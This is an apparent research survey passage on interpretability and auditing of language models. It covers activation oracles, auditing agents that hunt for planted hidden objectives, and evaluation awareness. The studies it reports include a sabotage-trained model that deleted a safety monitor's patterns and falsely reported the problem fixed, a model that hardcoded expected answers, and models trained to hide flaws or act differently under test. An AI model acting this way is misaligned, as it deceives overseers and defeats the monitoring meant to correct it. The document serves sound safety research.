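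"The model does not deceive" has no agreed formal statement. It could be formalized as "the model never outputs a sentence that its activations represent as false", but this would forbid the model to write fiction and still allow it to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Adding an intention to mislead to the definition would help, but then someone must define what counts as an intention in a network. A valid proof of the original version could still give false assurance.

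The attempt also shows that a person may have to understand more than a line of logic. Its definition refers to a pattern in the activations that represents a sentence as false. Anyone who approves the definition needs evidence that the chosen pattern has that role, which requires some understanding of the inside of the network. Some interpretability research therefore has to come before a proof about what a model believes or intends. If a claim is about inputs and outputs, people who understand the statement can leave the whole mechanism to a checker. Nobody needs to follow the proof itself for either kind of claim.

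### Help from AI with the statements

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine, including an AI system, can check even in principle whether a formal statement matches an informal question. They base their argument on the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 criticism of program verification. To prove the match, one would first need a formal version of the question, then a proof that this version matches the question, and so on, until someone simply judges that it does.

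This argument shows that no proof can close the specification gap, but not that a person must make the judgement. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest letting either people or AI agents compare statements with the intended claims, then rechecking a random sample to measure how often each is wrong. If agents made fewer mistakes than specialists, insisting on specialists would be hard to justify. Ammanamanchi and colleagues already use language models to look for mismatches, but say that people need to confirm the results.

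Checking a sample works better for a body of mathematics than for a single dangerous system. If specialists rechecked 100 of 722 comparisons and found no mistakes, about 20 of the 722 could still plausibly be wrong. Mathematicians could accept that and correct the errors as they found them, but a company relying on one statement about one model would want to know whether that statement was wrong.

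AI systems could also help people judge the statements by searching for behaviour that a statement permits but people would reject. For example, an AI system might point out that the coding agent forbidden to delete files could still overwrite them. The engineer would only have to recognise the problem, which is much easier than thinking of it.

This is the best reply to the demand for human comprehension, and it could greatly reduce how much people need to understand. It works less well for deception. Mathematicians usually agree on what a question means once they have seen enough examples, so an agent's comparison can be right or wrong. But people disagree about whether a flattering half-truth or a tactful omission is deceptive. An AI system can show them what each definition would allow, but they still have to choose one.

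## Whether an AI's interpretation of another AI can be trusted

The AI systems that explain neural networks are usually neural networks themselves, and nobody fully understands how they work. If people need an explanation of a network before they can trust it, they seem to need an explanation of the explainer too, and then of whatever explains the explainer. There are three ways to stop this regress:

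- Check each explanation by a method that does not depend on the explainer, such as using it to predict what the network will do with new inputs, or changing part of the network and observing the effect.
- Test the explainer on networks for which people already know the answer, and rely on its record.
- Use an explainer simple enough for people to understand.

### Agreement with human experts

Researchers often test an AI interpreter by comparing its explanations with those that human experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this method in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and concluded that it can mislead. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that researchers had already found in language models. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

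The agent had to work out what each component of a circuit does. Most components were attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Like InterpAgent, the agent ran experiments to test and revise its descriptions. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

Many of the agent's conclusions matched the experts', but a disagreement did not always mean that the agent was wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them, so scoring the agent by its agreement with the experts would have penalised it for being more accurate.

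Agreement was also weak evidence that the agent had worked out the answer from its experiments, because Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their functions without running any. GPT-5 also seemed to remember them. To test whether Claude used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues blended them with scrambled ones. Claude's answers became much worse once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the blend, so memory alone cannot explain its success. Below that level, its answers hardly changed, either because Claude remembered them or because it could still find the pattern despite the noise.

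### Checking by swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the network's output. They exchange the weights that determine where a head looks, then separately those that determine what it copies, and define the distance between the heads as

d = ½(√JSD_look + √JSD_copy),

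where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each exchange changes the network's next-word probabilities.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If a is a head's average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which lies between −1 and 1. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits.

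| Circuit's task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Claude without its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Naming the colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking what is in each box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

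The agent did better than chance but usually worse than the experts, and designing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage over reading a fixed set of results. Its best run beat the experts on three of the five circuits, so the score could help people choose among runs. But the score measures only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly.

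### Checking by prediction

An activation oracle is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. A reviewer might ask it whether the other model is hiding something. The verbaliser in Anthropic's translation method, by contrast, only writes a description. According to Anthropic's *Activation oracles*, an oracle is trained partly to predict the text just before or after the word whose activation it receives.

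This training makes correct answers hard to interpret. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the example of an oracle reporting that a model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. If the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the point where the activation was taken, the oracle may only have recovered them from the activation, and a person could have read them in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that oracles can sometimes answer from general knowledge. It also found that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that oracles confidently invented details when pressed.

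One way to avoid this problem is to test whether the tools improve predictions beyond what the text alone allows. Anthropic published such a test in 2026. An automated system called CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour by language models, edits the prompt and measures how the behaviour changes. Other agents then predict the results. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

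The tools' reports did not lead to better predictions, which removes one reason for trusting them. The reports may still have been true, since the transcripts may have contained everything the agents needed, or the agents may have used the tools badly. CHIVE's results were more useful as training data. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour also improved in settings outside their training. People can check such predictions by making the edits, without trusting the model's account of itself.

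### Finding what researchers have planted

Researchers can test an AI auditor by training a model to have a hidden flaw and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In a 2025 contest, three of four human teams discovered a planted objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) set the same challenge for an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. Anthropic had used the same challenge to develop the agent, so these figures may be too favourable.

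Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

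| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the model must continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Answers produced after shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful set-ups used varied prompts written by a second AI model and did not need access to the network's internals. Five tools that do use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. The same tools lowered the average by about 3.5 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

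Activation oracles were among the better internal tools. In one group of tests, the auditor found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts with an oracle and in only one without. But it succeeded 15 times when it had many pieces of text for the model to continue.

The auditor also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and a tool showed features for the input and output formats of these problems. The auditor saw the features but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

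Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, planting a behaviour may change only a small, readable part of a network. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily interpretability tools reveal a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method used to plant it.

### False alarms

AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty for the auditor. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one.

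In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions that had no such training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs deleted the patterns the monitor searched for and reported that the problem was fixed.

An AI agent tested all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary. Only one saboteur stood out clearly in the summary and average scores. The agent had usually flagged the others' sabotage in individual transcripts, but this didn't show in the averages because the harmless models also misbehaved at times. A researcher who did not know which models were which then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five correctly within two hours.

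Two harmless models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of flagging neither. The test was also easy, because the sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find planted flaws in models that make predictions about patients. The test also included models without flaws. As a further precaution, the researchers saved every command Astra sent and looked for attempts to inspect the testing software, which contained the planted flaw, because an auditor could have passed the test by finding the flaw there without auditing the model.

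### Explainers that people can understand

A linear probe is a very simple explainer. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the numbers by training the probe on labelled examples, such as activations from honest and dishonest answers. An engineer can understand everything the probe does, so no further explainer is needed to interpret it, just as mathematicians can trust a proof kernel small enough to understand in full.

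A simpler tool, such as a linear probe, may be nearly as accurate as an AI interpreter on narrow questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles trained for particular tasks consistently matched linear probes but never did significantly better.

A probe detects only what its training examples define, so somebody has to think of the danger first, whereas a researcher can ask an oracle an open question. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, and the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. An engineer can test whether the network uses the information by altering the activations along the probe's direction and observing the output.

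### Shared blind spots

Developers usually build an activation oracle from a copy of the model it will read, but Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that familiarity with a model can make an oracle worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give clues about a secret word such as "leaf" without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies and asked the oracles to name the secret word.

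| The oracle's training activations came from | Secret words named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside the least successful oracles, and undoing the training of their middle layers partly restored their ability to name it. Perhaps these oracles had learned to ignore a word that was present in the background throughout their training. The differences were smaller for copies that refused to give clues, and the experiment used only one base model and five words. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* examines a related problem, in which the oracle's base model has the same planted quirk as the model under audit.

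The failing oracles were often confident in their wrong answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests using well-calibrated confidence scores to set aside doubtful answers, but acknowledges that this would not catch confident mistakes.

A capable explainer might also mislead people deliberately, perhaps because it shares an aim with the model it examines. Its past accuracy would then be weaker evidence that it can be trusted, since it might recognise tests and answer honestly only in those. Checks that do not depend on the explainer would still expose many false claims. If it said that a feature had no effect on the output, an engineer could delete the feature and see whether the output changed. But these checks test only what the explainer reports, so they may miss a danger that it leaves out.

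### Second opinions

Using several explainers reduces the risk if they make different mistakes. Suppose three explainers each miss 20% of dangerous mechanisms. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of the mechanisms will go undetected by all three. But if half of each explainer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 10% will go undetected, and adding more explainers with that blind spot cannot bring the figure below 10%.

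Explainers from different developers are more likely to differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models for harmful tendencies, though mainly by studying behaviour. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, to judge the actions of AI agents. The more the two disagreed, the more likely the action was to be wrong. Given one right and one wrong action, they disagreed more about the wrong one 70% to 80% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check, but it misses cases where both models make the same mistake, which may happen because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

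Human interpreters also make mistakes, as the head in Pythia-160M shows. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38% of 50 automatically written feature explanations failed in some way, but that explanations by human experts scored lower than the automatic ones. The scoring may favour the way machines write, since automatic scores can miss errors. Still, it would be unreasonable to reject AI interpreters for an error rate that people would accept from one another.

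The better reason to keep a person involved is that people are likely to make different mistakes from the AI system. Their involvement helps only if they look at some of the evidence themselves. The researcher in the sabotage test caught two saboteurs by reading transcripts that the AI agent had flagged, and would probably have missed them if they had read only its summary.

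## How the choice of goal changes the methods

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results seemed unreliable. People with any of the goals discussed so far would want to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, but they would build different tools to find out.

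The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs of a test is to send it the same requests with and without those signs and compare the responses. This requires no explanation of the model's internals. But testers cannot be sure that the model takes any of their prompts for real use, so it helps to examine the internals too.

### One question, three ways to answer it

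Researchers who want people to understand the answer look for a mechanism they can describe, which means finding where the model detects a test and what this changes afterwards. Heidari and colleagues did part of this for six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a direction at each layer that should separate tests from real use. They then compared random real conversations with random questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model, the direction scored the benchmark question as more test-like more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

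The models seldom mentioned this. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign that it suspected a test, and a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted whether the answer would mention one. Heidari and colleagues also shifted the activations of four models towards "test". This made three of them talk about tests more, but it doesn't show that the models behave differently.

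*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It found that similar shifts in a model with 8 billion weights changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random shifts had no effect. Pushing the model towards "test" made it less safe, which is surprising because people usually worry that models behave better in tests. The paper also found that much of the apparent ability to recognise tests depends on the format of the prompt. A reader told that a model "believes it is being tested" may therefore think the model is suspicious when it has only detected a familiar format.

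For a machine-checkable answer, someone first has to write a formal claim, for example:

E_x |H(x, α) − H(x, 0)| ≤ 0.01 for every α from −1 to 1.

Here H(x, α) is the probability that the model does something harmful on prompt x after a program shifts its activations by α along the "test" direction, and E_x is the average over a specified set of prompts. The claim compares values of H on the same prompt before averaging, because otherwise a model that became more harmful on half the prompts and less harmful on the other half could pass. The model whose behaviour changed by 7.5 points would fail.

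Researchers could try to prove the claim with a compact proof, or estimate the left-hand side with an algorithm that satisfies ARC's matching sampling principle. Neither approach yet works for a large language model. Even if one did, the result would apply to suspicion only if the direction represented suspicion rather than, for example, the format of the prompt.

No one has to choose a direction in advance to use AI-written reports, such as the descriptions of Claude's activations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for mentions of tests. Anthropic presents the readable output as an advantage over its older tools, whose complex output trained researchers have to interpret. But the reports describe what the model suspects, not how that affects its behaviour. To find out, an agent could edit "this is a test" out of a description, turn the edited text back into activations and observe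 what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar in a toy setting, where they changed which responses Claude seemed to expect a reward for.

| | Human comprehension | Machine-checkable explanation | AI-written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers build | A short account of how the model registers a test and what this changes | A formal claim with a proof or an estimator | A model that describes activations in English |
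| What they optimise | Few parts with clear meanings | A tight bound or small error for the computation used | Reconstruction of the activations |
| How they score it | Whether readers can predict behaviour on new prompts | Whether the proof is valid and the bound useful, or how the estimate compares with sampling | Reconstruction, then experiments on the model |
| Main cost | Researchers' time | Computation, and the search for a proof | Computation for training and for each description |
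| Likely failure | A plausible story about the wrong concept | A useless bound, or a claim that misses the point | False statements that still help reconstruction |

Reports can also lose their value if developers train on them. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would encourage it to satisfy the reader. The model might then still suspect that it is being tested, but represent this in a form that the verbaliser fails to describe.

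### Training networks to be readable

Some methods have drawbacks that are justified only if a person will read the result. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

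Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

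Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a single list or a nested one. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Anyone who understands this can predict that the model will fail to close both brackets after a long list, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model did fail, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability that had not been trained to be readable.

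These are favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers broader evidence, finding that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary network.

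A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Making a network of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its readability, but Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

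Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the wrong mark. This evidence is early and comes from four-layer networks. To save computation, they suggest building a sparse counterpart for only a narrow range of situations, such as those involving deception. The question about tests would be a natural candidate, although researchers would still have to show that the large model uses the same mechanism as its sparse counterpart.

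### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to give readable answers without trying to make its internal workings readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

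Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays a sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

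In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and gave the father's age as 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so the verifier could catch the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

People got better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, and by the end they judged them as well as solutions from before training. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone.

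Here, training for a machine reader also helped human readers. The machine's limits seem to matter. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was much too small, training was unstable.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system with smaller models. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They didn't test whether people could judge the translations more easily.

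The translation only has to reach the solver's answer, so its steps may be unrelated to how the solver found that answer. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish checking a solution from explaining the model's reasoning. The translation is enough for someone who needs the father's age, but it does not help determine whether the model suspects a test, because the model can write the same clear solution either way.

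### What researchers can drop for a machine reader

If only a program will read an explanation, researchers do not have to name its features. The program can use the effect of a direction in the activations without a label such as "quotation marks". Researchers also do not have to accept the drawbacks of making a network sparse enough for people to read, or ask people to rate the explanation. Sparsity might still be worth some drawbacks, because a weight of zero adds no error to a bound and could make a proof shorter or tighter.

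Researchers still need some way to prefer one explanation to another, but it need not involve a reader. *Evaluating Explanations* defines an explanation E as "hard to vary" if no small edit increases

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity, for example its length in bits. Removing one of the five clocks from the account of modular addition would shorten it, but would also make it fit the network considerably worse. A program could make this comparison if someone specified how to measure the length.

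Anything that appears in the claim itself still needs a name. In the example about tests, people have to know what the chosen direction represents and what counts as harmful, but they don't need names for the thousands of other directions that a proof might use.

### People read the claim, machines check the rest

This suggests a mixed design, in which people read the claim and a summary while a program checks everything else. Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, built an early system of this kind and tried it on two small learned systems, one that balances a double pendulum and another that models a computer's processor usage. A user can ask when the system does something, what it does in a given situation, or in which circumstances certain inputs and outputs occur together. Fanoos answers in four steps:

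1. It divides the possible inputs into boxes, each of which gives a range for every input.
2. It works out a range that contains every output the network could produce from a box, and splits boxes where it needs more detail.
3. It keeps the boxes that might match the question. The answer may therefore include extra situations, but it should not leave out a relevant one.
4. It describes these boxes in terms from a prepared vocabulary, such as "high" for values in the top 10%. If no term fits, it prints the ranges.

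The user can then ask for a more or less abstract answer. A passenger in a self-driving car might want to know only that it brakes for pedestrians, while an engineer might want the exact motor commands. If the user adds "usually" to a question, the answer is based on random samples and has no formal guarantee.

Fanoos avoids a problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes work, where the readable argument differed from the one Lean had checked. Each term in the vocabulary has a formal definition, so a program can check that the description fits the boxes. However, someone has to define the vocabulary in advance, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 10 ranges gives 100,000 boxes, and doing the same for 1,000 inputs gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Fanoos splits boxes only where it needs to, but this is unlikely to keep the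 number manageable for a language model.

Ladner and Althoff divide the work similarly, on a smaller scale, in their recent proofs for language models. A person reads the list of features, and a program determines how far to rely on it.

For the question about tests, an AI system could propose directions that seem to represent being tested, and researchers could examine the evidence for each. Once they had approved a direction and a definition of harm, a program could measure or bound how much the model's behaviour changes along that direction. An official would then read the claim, the range of prompts it covers and the cases in which behaviour changed most, and could understand them without following the calculation. If the program had only tested samples, the summary would need to state that, because a reader could mistake a measurement for a guarantee.

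### Matching the goal to the job

If the aim is insight, meaning that people know why a network works as it does, someone has to understand the explanation. A proof or an estimate can help people find or test that explanation. The explanation doesn't have to cover the whole network. The bracket circuit, for example, gave a useful insight into only one kind of mistake.

For assurance, the choice of goal depends on whether people can state the property they care about. If they can, and there are too many cases for anyone to read, only a machine can check them all. If they can't, a program has nothing to check, so people need to look for dangers first. They can then use a program to check for the dangers they find, as with the coding agent that overwrites files.

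The choice of methods is widest when the goal is to change a network. A program can try thousands of edits and keep those that improve a score, as long as the score captures what people want. Understanding becomes more useful when an edit might have side effects that the score would miss. For instance, removing a direction that seems to represent a model's recognition of tests could make its test results more informative. But if the direction really represented the format of a prompt, removing it might only make the model worse at reading benchmarks.

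A limited budget can force a choice between the two goals even where both are possible in principle. A developer has to decide before training whether to pay for a sparse, readable network, because nobody can make a finished network sparse without changing how it works. The developer can choose between written reports and formal checks after training, and can apply both to the same weights.
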